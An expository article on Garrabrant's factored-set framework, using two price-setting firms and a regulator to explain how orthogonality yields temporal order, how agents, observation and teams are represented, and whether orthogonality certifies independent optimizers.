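Suppose the second controller in the copying wiring makes an error 10 per cent of the time. The match rate is then 0.9 whatever A is, so M is independent of A. B equals 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the second controller instead chooses separately, picking 1 with probability 0.66, then A and B are independent. The match rate is now 0.66 when A = 1 and 0.34 when A = 0, so M depends on A. Each controller chooses 1 as often as before, but the inferred order is different.

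The last column of the table shows what happens if the copying errors depend on A.

| | Copying, 10% errors | Separate choices | Copying, 10% errors if A = 1, 20% if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(B = 1) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Match rate if A = 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Match rate if A = 0 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Match rate if B = 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Match rate if B = 0 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
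| Independent pair | A and M | A and B | None |
| Inferred order | A and M strictly before B | A and B strictly before M | None |

In the last case, the second controller still copies the first, but no pair is independent, so we cannot infer an order. A shared signal could produce exactly the same data. In the shared wiring, all the probabilities match those in the last column if C equals 1 about 72.7 per cent of the time and the two controllers invert it about 5.9 and 8.1 per cent of the time. A regulator could not determine from any amount of data on A and B whether one firm watches the other or both follow a newsletter.

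Even with steady errors, the inferred order depends on ruling out a coincidence. The data in the first column could also come from a first controller that copies the second, with errors 4.5 per cent of the time when B = 1 and 20.6 per cent of the time when B = 0. Faithfulness excludes this explanation because M would be independent of A only if the error rates were finely balanced.

Less finely balanced error rates can also mislead a regulator. Suppose the first controller copies the second, with error rates of 5 and 20 per cent, and B equals 1 with probability 0.66. The match rate is 0.902 when A = 1 and 0.892 when A = 0. This difference reaches two standard errors only after about 16,500 observations, or 45 years of daily prices. Until then, the regulator would probably list A and M as orthogonal and infer the wrong leader.

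### Every case for two binary actions

For two binary actions, we can list everything the method could find. Suppose that all four combinations of A and B have positive probability. Two variables can be independent only if every value of one occurs with every value of the other. With four worlds, two non-constant variables can meet this condition only if each splits the worlds into two pairs, and only A, B and M do so. Holding a third variable fixed adds nothing, because if it varies at all, each of its parts has at most three worlds, which is too few for the values of two varying variables to occur in every combination.

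| Independent pairs | What follows under faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Only A and B | A and B are strictly before M |
| Only A and M | A and M are strictly before B |
| Only B and M | B and M are strictly before A |
| None | No order |
| Two or three | No model fits, so at least one independence is a coincidence |

A regulator can create the coincidence in the last row by accident. Suppose the record shows only whether each price is above that firm's own median, so that A and B each equal 1 half the time. Then A and B are as likely to both be 1 as to both be 0, and when they differ, either one is equally likely to be the 1. M is therefore independent of A and of B, no matter how the firms are connected. Equilibrium play in matching pennies has the same effect.

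Probabilities close to one half also make the direction hard to find. In the copying wiring with 10 per cent errors, the dependence between B and M shows that B is the copy. This dependence reaches two standard errors after about 60 observations if A equals 1 with probability 0.7, but takes about 28,000 if that probability is 0.51.

### What a third controller reveals

In the shared wiring, A and B share the factor C, A and M share U1, and B and M share U2. So with two controllers reading a shared signal, no two of these variables are orthogonal. If a third controller reads the same signal, the history of the first controller's action is {U1, C}, and the history of whether the other two match is {U2, U3}. These histories are disjoint, so each controller's action is orthogonal to whether the other two match.

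Suppose a newsletter recommends a high price 30 per cent of the time and a low price otherwise. Three firms follow it, but each independently does the opposite 10 per cent of the time. The second firm charges a high price 74 per cent of the time when the first does, and 14 per cent of the time when the first charges a low price. But the second and third firms charge the same price as each other 82 per cent of the time, whichever price the first charges.

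These orthogonalities imply that any factor in the histories of two of the actions is in the histories of all three. Suppose a factor is in the histories of the first two actions. It can't be in the history of the variable for whether the second and third actions match, because that variable is orthogonal to the first action. But the third action and this variable together determine the second action, so the factor must be in the history of the third action.

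In this case, a regulator could rule out a private connection between two of the firms but would still not know what the common factor is. It could be the newsletter, or the choice of one firm that the other two copy with steady errors. If the firms were copying a leader, the leader's action would also be independent of whether it matches each follower, which isn't true in the newsletter example.

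Independences like these are not always available. Garrabrant notes that if a model has many more worlds than the observer can distinguish, and f is chosen at random, there will probably be no orthogonality among the observed variables apart from trivial cases. He suggests that the probabilities themselves might then be informative. A model with n binary factors has n adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over k observable worlds has k − 1. If k is larger than n + 1, the model cannot produce most of the possible distributions, and data from one of those would rule it out. With two binary actions, k is 4 and the shared wiring has three factors, so k equals n + 1 and this count cannot rule out the model.

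### Orthogonality goes in and order comes out

The regulator has already listed A and B as orthogonal, and the method uses this to infer that both actions are strictly before M in the separate wiring. The method therefore can't test whether A and B are orthogonal.

An inferred order can extend one orthogonality to others, since whatever is orthogonal to a variable is also orthogonal to everything before it. But the first list must contain an orthogonality to start from. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, whose values are the observable worlds. In this model, all non-constant variables have the same history, so they are all entangled and none is strictly before another. If the regulator lists only dependences found in the data, this model fits the database, so the regulator can't infer from the database that two non-constant variables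 are orthogonal or that one is strictly before the other.

The one-factor model can even reproduce the data from two controllers that choose separately. In that model, the independence of A and B is a coincidence among the probabilities of the four worlds. A regulator who prefers the two-factor model relies on faithfulness, or on that model having two adjustable probabilities instead of three.

The orthogonalities that the regulator accepts set a minimum number of factors. Each non-constant variable has at least one factor in its history, and mutually orthogonal variables share none. If ten firms' prices vary and are mutually orthogonal, there must therefore be at least ten factors, and so at least 2^10 = 1,024 worlds.

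This doesn't give the number of decision-makers, since one firm may produce two factors by tossing two coins, and a factor may be the weather. Garrabrant observes that a model with two factors, one for an agent and one for its environment, "forgets which factor is the agent". In the example of the two controllers, the orthogonal variables in the separate wiring are the two decisions, and the third variable is their comparison. In the copying wiring, the orthogonal variables are one decision and the absence of a copying error, and the other decision is derived from them. Without labels, we can use the method to identify which of the three variables is derived, but not which are decisions.

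### Grue and the choice of basic variables

Garrabrant also interprets the two-bit example as a result about concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. It is *bleen* if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and *grue* if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. The names come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1950s what makes ordinary colour concepts better for prediction than artificial ones like grue.

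Any two of colour, number and grue determine the third, so their definitions alone don't show which are basic. But if number is orthogonal to colour, and both vary, then both are strictly before grue. Garrabrant sees this as a formal version of the idea that colour and number are more primitive than grue. He thinks being primitive is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world.

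The copying wiring has the same structure, with A as the number, M as the colour and B as grue. So the second firm's price (B) is derived, and whether the prices match (M) is basic. Most people would find the price more natural, because a firm chooses it and customers pay it. A regulator can still be right to ask about a variable that is derived in the model.

As with the two controllers, the data can't show which concepts are basic if number and colour are both fair.

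### From "before" to "causes"

Mayer uses a similar example to infer a causal direction. Suppose we observe two variables V1 and V2, which may be real numbers, and find that V1 is independent of V1 + V2. Under faithfulness, V1 is then orthogonal to the sum. Since the sum and V2 together determine V1, every factor in h(V1) must be in h(V2), so V1 is before V2. The same argument works for any operation whose result, together with V2, determines V1, including xor.

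To infer causation from "before", Mayer assumes that the variables belong to a causal model in which each one also depends on its own noise source. The noise of V1 is in h(V1), so it must also be in h(V2). It can reach V2 only through V1, so V1 is an ancestor of V2 in the causal graph. If the model has no other variables, V1 is a parent of V2.

Suppose the second firm observes the first firm's price and sets its own so that the two add up to 200 euros, apart from an independent error. The sum then depends only on the error, so the sum is independent of the first price. A regulator who accepts the assumptions could infer that the first price influences the second.

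The assumption about noise is strong for optimizing processes, because an exact policy has no noise of its own. It rules out a firm that copies the newsletter exactly, whose price can be strictly before a rival's without influencing it. The copying data with 10 per cent errors could come from such a case. The shared wiring can produce those data, but only if U1 never varies, which makes A an exact copy or an exact inversion of C.

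Mayer calls this a toy setting, and the result depends largely on the choice of the sum. If the second firm matches only part of each change in the first price, neither the sum nor the difference will be independent of the first price. A regulator could look for another combination that is, such as the second price minus 0.8 times the first. But if the two prices jointly follow a normal distribution, such a combination always exists in both directions, because subtracting the best linear prediction of one price from the other leaves a remainder that is independent of the price used to predict. Each price would then be strictly before the other, which is impossible, so at least one of the independences must be a coincidence. The direction therefore can't be inferred this way when prices are normally distributed, just as it can't for bits when the coins are fair.

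### Is there always a way to find out what follows?

The two proofs about bits are short, but Garrabrant did not know in 2021 whether the general problem is *decidable*. It is decidable if some procedure can take any database and any proposed order and correctly determine, in finitely many steps, whether the order follows from the database.

A computer can check finite models one by one in order of size, since each check takes a finite time. If the order doesn't follow from the independence data, the computer will eventually find a model that fits the data but doesn't have that order. If the order does follow, the search never ends, because a larger model might still be a counterexample. Garrabrant suggests looking for a size limit above which every model has the same order among the observed variables as some smaller model. The search could then stop at that limit.

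To show that an order follows, a computer could search for proofs like the ones for two and three bits. If a set of proof rules could derive every order that follows, running the two searches side by side would solve the problem. No such set of rules appears to be known.

Even a decidable problem could be too slow to solve in practice. The twelve worlds in the hidden-factor model can be arranged as a single factor with twelve values, or as 2 × 6, 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3. For each arrangement, there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, ways to map the twelve worlds to eight observable ones, although many differ only in their labels. Garrabrant also did not know whether the search for proofs could be made efficient.

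Garrabrant and colleagues did not return to decidability in 2024, and Mayer lists causal discovery as further work but does not mention decidability. The question appears to have no published answer.

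## How the framework represents agents, observations and teams

Temporal inference can show which of three variables is derived, but not which of them are decisions, so anyone testing whether two decision-makers are independent must first specify which variable represents each. Garrabrant proposes representing an agent as a partition of the worlds, with one part for each of the agent's options. A firm that can charge a high or a low price, for example, divides the worlds into those where it charges the high price and those where it charges the low one. He calls this part of his work much more speculative than the rest and warns that some of the ideas may lead nowhere.

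### Policy or action

An agent's options can be actions or policies, and the difference matters as soon as one agent responds to another. Suppose the first controller chooses a bit A, and the second sees A before it chooses B. Let B0 be the second controller's reply if A is 0, and B1 its reply if A is 1. The factors are A, B0 and B1, as in the example of rain and a wet sidewalk, and the two replies give four policies:

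| B0 | B1 | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always choose 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Copy A |
| 1 | 0 | Reverse A |
| 1 | 1 | Always choose 1 |

The action B depends on all three factors, as the wet sidewalk does, so it is entangled with A. The policy is the pair (B0, B1), which has history {B0, B1}, so the policy is orthogonal to A.

If a regulator represents the second firm by its price, the firm fails the test merely because it looks at its rival. The price also describes the firm's decision poorly, since it depends partly on what the rival did. The firm itself decides the rule it uses to set its price, and the regulator can ask whether anything shapes both that rule and the rival's price.

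A policy orthogonal to A can still make the action depend completely on A, as "copy A" does. The policy must also vary within the model, because a constant policy would pass the orthogonality test automatically.

### Observing an event

The second controller sees A, and Garrabrant has a definition of what that means. Let K be the agent's partition, and let W be a partition that captures everything the agent cares about. For an event E, let X_E be the partition of the worlds into those where E happens and those where it doesn't. Then K *observes* E with respect to W if two conditions hold:

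1. K ⊥ X_E. The agent's choice has no effect on whether E happens.
2. K ⊥ W | not E. If E doesn't happen, the agent's choice has no effect on anything it cares about.

This means the agent can safely choose as if E were certain, even though E may not happen, because its choice can't prevent E and would make no difference without E.

Let W be the pair (A, B), and let the agent be the reply B1 alone. B1 is orthogonal to A, so the first condition holds for the event "A is 1". In the worlds where A is 0, only B0 affects W, so the second condition holds too. The part of the second controller that decides how to reply to a 1 can therefore assume that A is 1.

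The whole policy does not observe this event. When A is 0, the policy still determines B through B0, so the second condition fails. A firm that writes its complete pricing rule in advance can't plan only for a high price from its rival.

### Observing a variable

To cover the whole policy, Garrabrant defines what it means to observe a partition X with parts x_0, x_1 and so on. K observes X with respect to W if K ⊥ X and the agent can be split into partitions K_0, K_1 and so on, one for each part of X, so that

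- K is the common refinement of all the K_i
- K_i ⊥ W | not x_i, for every i

Under this definition, the agent consists of subagents, each of which matters only if its own value of X occurs. The second controller meets the definition for A, with B0 and B1 as the subagents. If we represented the controller by its action instead of its policy, it would fail the condition K ⊥ X. Representing agents by their actions would mean that no agent could observe anything it responded to, which is a strong reason to use policies.

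Whether an agent observes something also depends on W. Suppose the second firm publishes a promise to match any price cut, and the promise attracts customers even if the rival never cuts its price. If W includes sales, the firm's planned reply to a low price affects W even when the rival's price is high. The firm therefore no longer observes the price in Garrabrant's sense, although it still sees it.

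In the copying wiring, the second controller doesn't observe A with respect to (A, B), even though its action depends on A. To observe A, it would have to be able to choose its reply to A = 0 separately from its reply to A = 1. But B = A xor U2, so the controller has only one free bit, U2, which makes it either copy A or reverse it. Splitting this bit into two subagents doesn't separate the replies, because at least one subagent must be U2 itself, and U2 affects B whatever A is.

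An agent with only one option observes every variable, since it has no choice that could affect anything. This definition of observation is about what an agent can decide separately, and only indirectly about what information reaches it.

### Transparent Newcomb

Garrabrant illustrates the two conditions with two thought experiments from decision theory, each violating one condition. The first is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes it, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either nothing or $1 million. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box.

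In Gary Drescher's transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. According to an entry on LessWrong, the rule needs this detail because an agent might take both boxes on seeing the second one full, but only the second on seeing it empty. A predictor that tried to fill the box exactly when this agent would end up taking one box would fail whether or not it filled the box.

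The agent's policy consists of a reply to a full box and a reply to an empty one. With a predictor that is never wrong, the outcomes are:

| Reply to a full box | Reply to an empty box | Second box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Either | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |

The reply to a full box determines whether the box is full, so the two are the same partition and the first condition fails. Garrabrant described the ordinary problem similarly in the interview with Filan. He said that with a perfect predictor, one variable, what the agent does, goes into both the filling of the boxes and the choice.

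An agent that assumes the box is full will reason that taking a second box adds $1,000. But agents that reason this way find the box empty. Occasional errors by the predictor don't change the conclusion, because the contents still depend on the reply as well as on the error. The second condition does hold for the reply to a full box, because if the box is empty, the payoff depends only on the reply to an empty box.

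Firms can be in the same position. If the first firm raises its price only when it expects the second to follow, the second firm's reply to a high price is part of the reason the price is high. The second firm sees the price but can't treat it as independent of its own policy, and a regulator who compares that policy with the first firm's price will find them entangled.

### Counterfactual mugging

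Vladimir Nesov posed the other thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has now landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

The agent's choice is its reply to tails, which has no effect on the coin, so the first condition holds for the event "tails". The second condition fails because the same choice decides whether the agent gets $10,000 if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100) and refusing is worth nothing, but after the coin lands tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

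People disagree about whether to pay. According to an entry on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes if the predictor regularly makes such offers in their environment. Nesov pointed out that the maxim "rationalists should win" could be read as advice to refuse.

Under Garrabrant's definition, the answer depends on the choice of W, so the definition alone doesn't settle the dispute. If W contains the payoffs after both heads and tails, the agent does not observe tails. If the agent stops caring about the heads worlds once it has seen tails, W is constant in those worlds, the second condition holds, and the agent can treat tails as certain. The disagreement is therefore about whether W should include payoffs from outcomes that the coin has ruled out.

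Garrabrant also suggests that an agent might adopt orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. Someone who sees a coin land heads may assume that their decision has no effect on the worlds where it lands tails, even if this is only approximately true. A firm that makes this kind of assumption could lose money if its supplier gives discounts in good years only to firms it expects to pay extra in a shortage.

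### When "had it chosen otherwise" has a definite meaning

Two agents seem independent if one would have acted the same way had the other chosen differently. The chimera function formalizes this idea for factors, because it changes some factors of a world and keeps the rest fixed. But there may be several ways to change a variable that is not a factor.

Garrabrant calls a variable X *counterfactable* if it equals the common refinement of all the factors in its history, which means that the value of X determines each of those factors. There is then only one way to give X a new value. The second controller's policy is counterfactable because it determines both B0 and B1, but its action is not counterfactable.

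For example, suppose A is 0 and the second controller's policy is to copy A, so B is 0. If B had been 1, the two actions might still have matched, because A would also have been 1 and the second controller would have copied it. Or they might have differed, because A would still have been 0 and the second controller would have had a different policy.

Often we only need to answer a counterfactual question about some outcome W. Let H(X) be the common refinement of the factors in X's history. X is *counterfactable relative to* W if H(X) ⊥ W | X. This means that once we know X, how it came about makes no difference to W. For example, if customers look only at the second firm's price, its sales don't depend on whether a higher price would have come from a new policy or from a change by the rival. The question "how much would it have sold at a higher price?" therefore has a definite answer. It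 has no definite answer if customers compare the two firms' prices, because sales then depend on the rival's price too.

We can apply this definition to the actions in the three original wirings:

| Wiring | If A had been different, B would have been | If B had been different, A would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | The same | The same |
| Shared | No definite answer | No definite answer |
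| Copying | Different | No definite answer |

In the shared wiring, A could have been different because of U1, which doesn't affect B, or because of C, which also reverses B. In the copying wiring, A could have been different only because of U1, which also changes B. B could have been different because of U1 or U2, but U2 doesn't affect A.

Both answers for the separate wiring follow from orthogonality. If X is orthogonal to W, no factor in X's history affects W, so W stays the same however X changes. So when two agents' actions are orthogonal, we can always say that each agent would have acted as it did whatever the other had chosen.

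In November 2022, Garrabrant used the same idea to compare two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one would expect after learning that the agent took it. He argued that when an action isn't counterfactable, each theory replaces it with a more detailed event that is counterfactable.

Suppose A is a fair bit and the second controller's action, B, matches A 90 per cent of the time, whichever value A takes. Suppose also that both actions are 0, and consider what would have happened if B had been 1. The causal method sets the second controller's replies to both values of A to 1 and leaves A at 0. The evidential method resamples all the factors in B's history conditional on B being 1, so A becomes 1 with probability 0.9. If the second controller's options are its four policies, the methods agree,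 because neither changes A.

Garrabrant considers both methods too extreme. When two people with similar minds face the same dilemma, they have some but not all of their reasoning in common, so the answer depends on which part would have been different. For example, if two firms use the same pricing software, a different price at one firm could have come from different software, which would change both firms' prices, or from different settings at that firm.

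The history of a real event may include almost everything that happened before it, which would leave very few variables counterfactable. A regulator can shorten the histories by holding fixed whatever happened before the two firms began setting prices, or by using a coarse description of the market.

### Cartesian frames

The definitions so far take for granted that someone has chosen the agent's partition. An earlier framework of Garrabrant's has the agent built in. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* as a set of acts for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives an outcome for each combination of the two. In one of their examples, a driver chooses a road, and the outcomes are numbers for how much she likes the result:

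| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The six cells can serve as the worlds of a factored set whose two factors are the road and the weather. Together with a map from worlds to outcomes, this set forms a factored set model of the kind used for temporal inference. The model omits only the labels marking which factor is the agent and which is the environment. Swapping the rows and columns gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment, and both frames correspond to the same model.

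Garrabrant told Filan that he was dissatisfied with Cartesian frames because they assume that the agent's part and the environment's part can be changed separately. He wanted to derive this property from something more basic, and the attempt led him to orthogonality.

Frames can also represent several agents. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adds one dimension to the table for each agent. An agent *controls* a property of the outcome if it has one option that guarantees the property and another that rules it out, whatever everyone else does.

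Control differs from entanglement, as the example of the two controllers shows. If the second controller must choose B without seeing A, neither controller controls whether the actions match. If it can instead choose a policy that sets B based on A, it controls the match completely, because it can either copy A or reverse it. The policy it chooses is still orthogonal to A. A regulator who finds a firm's policy orthogonal to its rival's price therefore can't conclude that the firm has little power over how the two prices relate.

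### Subagents and teams

A group of agents can itself count as an agent. In the theory of frames, there are two basic ways to get a *subagent* from a larger agent:

- *Committing* removes some of the options and leaves the environment unchanged. A driver who promises not to take the country road is a subagent of the driver she was before.
- *Externalizing* moves some of the choices into the environment. A sales department is a subagent of its company, and the choices of the other departments become part of its environment.

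Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises from a larger agent that first commits to some of its options and then externalizes some of the remaining choices.

Externalizing corresponds to a model with three factors: X and Y, the choices of two members of a team, and Z, the state of the team's environment. The outcome is a function of all three. The first member chooses X, and its environment consists of Y and Z. The team chooses the pair (X, Y), and its environment is only Z. The same model therefore represents the member as one factor and the team as a pair of factors.

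The separate wiring fits this description, with U1 and U2 as the two choices and C as the environment. If U1 and U2 are local decisions about prices, they could belong to two rival firms or to two shops of one chain, and the factors do not determine which. There are six ways to treat some of three factors as the agent and the rest as its environment, and 1,022 ways with ten factors. Two orthogonal factors may therefore be two agents, two parts of one team, or an agent and its environment.

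Orthogonality rules out one kind of team. Suppose the chain orders its shops to charge the same price. The team has then committed to two of its four pairs of prices, 00 and 11, which don't form a product. Within the remaining worlds, the two prices are entangled, just as they are when a regulator holds fixed whether they match. If the prices are orthogonal and both vary, the team has made no such commitment, though its members may still serve the same owner.

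In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant proposed a definition of subagents that uses factored sets directly. C is a subagent of D, with respect to a world model W, if C ⊥ W | D. He had in mind a team that discusses its plans in private (C) and affects the world only through its official output (D). Anyone who knows the output then learns nothing more about the world from the discussions. This no longer holds if a member leaks the discussions to customers.

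By this definition, any two partitions form a larger agent when combined, because the pair fixes the value of each. Two rival firms are therefore subagents of the pair, even if they have never communicated. The definition also covers things that nobody would call agents. If the price of oil affects sales only through the two firms' prices, it is also a subagent of the pair. Filan noticed that the roles of C and W can be exchanged, which would make the rest of the world a subagent of the team.

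Garrabrant was content with this and said he was trying to avoid choosing which partitions count as agents. He also said that defining an agent had become harder for him since he developed factored sets. He had earlier thought of agency as a kind of time travel, because a future meal seems to cause the drive to the shop. In a factored set, two variables can have one order across the whole set of worlds and a different order within part of it. He suggested that agents might be found where these orders differ, but he called this a vague hope, and it would not by itself show whether two agents belong to one team.

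## Whether orthogonality certifies independent optimizers

Suppose a regulator represents two firms by their pricing policies, chooses the factors and finds that the policies are orthogonal. To conclude that the firms are two independent optimizers, the regulator needs four premises:

1. Each partition captures everything about its process that matters.
2. The factors are the right ones and omit no common source.
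3. Disjoint histories exclude every relevant kind of dependence.
4. Both processes are optimizers.

No published work appears to state this argument. The premises are an inference from Garrabrant's definitions and from what the conclusion requires.

### What a policy leaves out

A partition that records a firm's rule for responding to its rival's prices leaves out the firm's goal, how it arrived at the rule and what it believes about its customers. These omissions matter because a coarser partition can have a smaller history. If full descriptions of two firms are orthogonal, so are any parts of those descriptions, but the parts can be orthogonal even when the full descriptions are not.

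Suppose each firm's rule has three entries, which give its price when the rival charges little, when the rival charges a lot, and when supplies run short. Each firm's own staff decide the first two (U1 for one firm, U2 for the other). The third comes from a consultant's manual, C, that both firms bought. If the regulator records only the first two entries, the histories are {U1} and {U2}, which don't overlap, so the firms pass. But the histories of the full rules, {U1, C} and {U2, C}, share C, so the regulator would have certified two firms whose prices will move together in the next shortage.

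Goals can stay hidden in the same way. A firm that wants profit and a firm that wants market share may set prices by the same rule in ordinary times and differ only in a price war. If one investor chose both firms' goals, their prices in ordinary times may not reveal that.

The regulator can add missing details to its description of each firm, and composition makes this easier. If one firm's rule, goal and training are each orthogonal to all three of the other firm's, then the descriptions that combine them are also orthogonal, so nine comparisons are enough. But every added detail can enlarge a history. A partition that identifies the whole world has every factor in its history, so it is entangled with everything that varies. The regulator therefore has to stop adding details before a description identifies the whole world, and its verdict covers only the details it chose to include.

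### Missing sources and shared pasts

Two distinct factors are always orthogonal, so if a model makes each firm's policy a separate factor, the policies will pass the test whatever the firms are doing. If one programmer wrote both pricing programs, or one vendor trained both on the same sales records, this model omits the common source, and checking orthogonality will not reveal the omission.

Adding the missing sources would instead make the test too strict. A complete model would include the programmers' education, the programming language they both use and the history of the town. Every policy would then share a factor with every other, so no pair would pass the test.

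Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, discuss a similar problem in a theory of how to infer causes from single objects. Two people who are not relatives have very similar DNA because both are human. The similarity shows a common past, but not a family connection. To look for closer ancestry, one has to check whether the two sequences are still similar given a description of human DNA in general. They conclude that any claim about whether two objects are causally linked must state the background information.

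The corresponding step in a factored set is to hold the shared source fixed. Let C be the vendor's design, and let U1 and U2 be the changes each firm made to it. If the policies are orthogonal given C, the regulator can report that the firms are independent apart from the vendor.

As with the newsletter, holding the source fixed removes from the test every connection that runs through it, whether the source is a common price list or a common programming language. If neither firm changed the design, there is also no variation left to test. A regulator should therefore hold fixed only the sources it is willing to accept, and let vary any source it suspects of coordinating the firms.

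Another reply is Garrabrant's suggestion that an agent might treat orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. The agent doesn't try to trace every common source and accepts the risk of being wrong.

The cost of a wrong assumption depends on the decision. Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price for one day, without seeing the other's choice. Their profits, in thousands of euros, are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
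|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 3 | 0 |
| Charge low | 5 | 1 |

A firm that assumes orthogonality will charge the low price, which earns more whatever the rival does. Now suppose both managers learned from the same textbook, so that their choices match with probability p, whichever price the first manager picks. Given a high price, the first firm's expected profit is 3p. Given a low price, it is p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. The high price is better by this calculation only if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that, the assumption leads to the same decision as the calculation and costs nothing. If the choices always match, it costs 2,000 euros a day. (Causal decision theorists would reject the calculation, because the first manager's choice does not affect the second's.)

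So a false assumption of orthogonality can still be useful to an agent. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to find out whether the firms are independent, because the regulator can't start by assuming that they are.

### Two copies of one program

If the factors are independent, disjoint histories rule out statistical dependence between two policies, but not a connection through something that the model holds constant.

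Suppose two machines run the same deterministic program, which takes no input, and the model contains only worlds in which they run that program. Their outputs are constant and therefore orthogonal, like the prices of two firms that charge 100 euros in every world. Yet someone who doesn't know what the program prints can look at one machine's output and learn what the other will print.

In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant mentioned two calculators as an example of such a pair. Strictly, neither calculator's output is a function of the other's, but in a high-level model of the situation, each is more or less a function of the other.

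The reply is to let the program vary. Garrabrant requires every factor to have at least two parts, so a program that is the same in every world can't be a factor. Once the model includes worlds with different programs, the program becomes a factor P. If both outputs depend only on P, they both have the history {P} and are therefore entangled. If the two machines also always print the same thing, their outputs are the same partition, so the framework treats them as one variable.

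The two models are consistent. The program cannot change in the first model, so no change in one output could accompany a change in the other, whereas in the second model any change to the program that alters one output alters both.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents run the same program and each chooses whether to cooperate, with no contact between them. The two firms' profits have the payoff structure of a standard prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation. One argument favors the low price because it earns more whatever the twin does. Another favors the high price because the twin will make the same choice, so the real options are 3,000 euros for two high prices and 1,000 for two low ones.

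The verdict on whether the twins' choices are orthogonal depends on what the model lets vary:

| What varies | History of the first choice | History of the second choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | Orthogonal |
| The shared program, P | {P} | {P} | Entangled |
| Each twin's random errors, N1 and N2 | {N1} | {N2} | Orthogonal |
| P, N1 and N2 | {P, N1} | {P, N2} | Entangled, but orthogonal given P |
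| Separate programs, P1 and P2 | {P1} | {P2} | Orthogonal |

The argument for the low price needs a model like the one with separate programs, where one twin's program can change while the other's stays the same, so the question "what if I alone charged less?" has an answer. The argument for the high price fits the model where only the shared program varies, because the twins choose the same price in every world of that model.

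Orthogonality therefore can't settle the dilemma, since people who disagree about it will also disagree about which worlds to include. But it does show that some positions are inconsistent. If someone accepts that only the shared program can vary, they can't also argue that the low price is better whatever the twin does, because the model has no worlds where one twin earns 5,000 euros and the other earns nothing.

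If nothing varies, the outputs are orthogonal, but each twin has only one option and there is no decision to discuss.

The model with only random errors omits a different connection between the twins. Suppose the program charges the high price but makes a random error one time in ten. The twins' errors are independent, but their error rates are equal because they run the same program. An ordinary factored set allows N1 and N2 to have any probabilities, so the equal rates are a coincidence in that model.

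Garrabrant told Filan about a possible extension in which a factored set comes with a group of symmetries, such as swapping one factor with another. Only distributions that the swaps leave unchanged would be permitted. For a string of bits, this would make the bits independent and give them all the same probability. Such a structure could represent two copies with separate errors and a common error rate. Garrabrant called the idea formal but wrong as it stood, and he did not expect the fundamental theorem to hold in the same way.

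### Comparing the programs themselves

Janzing and Schölkopf have a measure that can detect copying even when the program never varies. It relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. The information that two strings have in common is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. This is the number of bits saved by describing them together. The strings are *algorithmically independent* if I(x : y) is close to zero. If it is well above zero, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that one object influenced the other or that something else influenced both.

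A regulator could apply the measure to the text of two pricing programs. Suppose the shortest description of each is 50,000 bits long. If the programs are identical, describing both takes barely more than 50,000 bits, so they share about 50,000 bits. If describing both takes 100,000 bits, they share nothing.

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate how algorithmic dependence differs from statistical dependence with two long strings that turn out to be equal. If each pair of digits is a separate draw from the same distribution, the matches are strong statistical evidence of dependence. If each whole string is a single observation, they are not, because the source might always produce this pair, and two constants are statistically independent. Under the algorithmic measure, the match still needs an explanation, such as one engineer having designed both of the machines that produced the strings.

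The measure also detects a shared plan behind separate random choices. Suppose two firms each sell 1,000 products and share a list of 1,000 random bits, one for each product. Depending on the bit, a firm prices the product high either nine days in ten or one day in ten. Each firm makes its own random draws every day. In a model where the list is fixed, the two firms' prices are orthogonal. But a month of the first firm's prices is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole list, so the second firm's record can then be described in about 1,000 fewer bits. Janzing and Schölkopf use a similar construction to show that algorithmic dependence can be large when statistical dependence is zero.

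Two unconnected sources can produce a long match if what they produce has a short description. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, and the digits are the start of π. The string has a short description, so they could easily have thought of it separately. Two firms that both charge cost plus ten per cent likewise share almost no algorithmic information, because their pricing rule is short. The rules in the two-controller example are also too short for the measure to be useful, because the constant that the theory ignores may be larger than the rules.

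The regulator cannot compute the measure, because no procedure finds K(x) for every string. An ordinary compression program gives only an upper limit, so it may miss an overlap between two programs. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that a good encryption scheme makes a text look random to anyone without the key, so a firm could hide a copied program by encrypting it. They also leave the threshold for dependence to the context, as statisticians do with significance levels.

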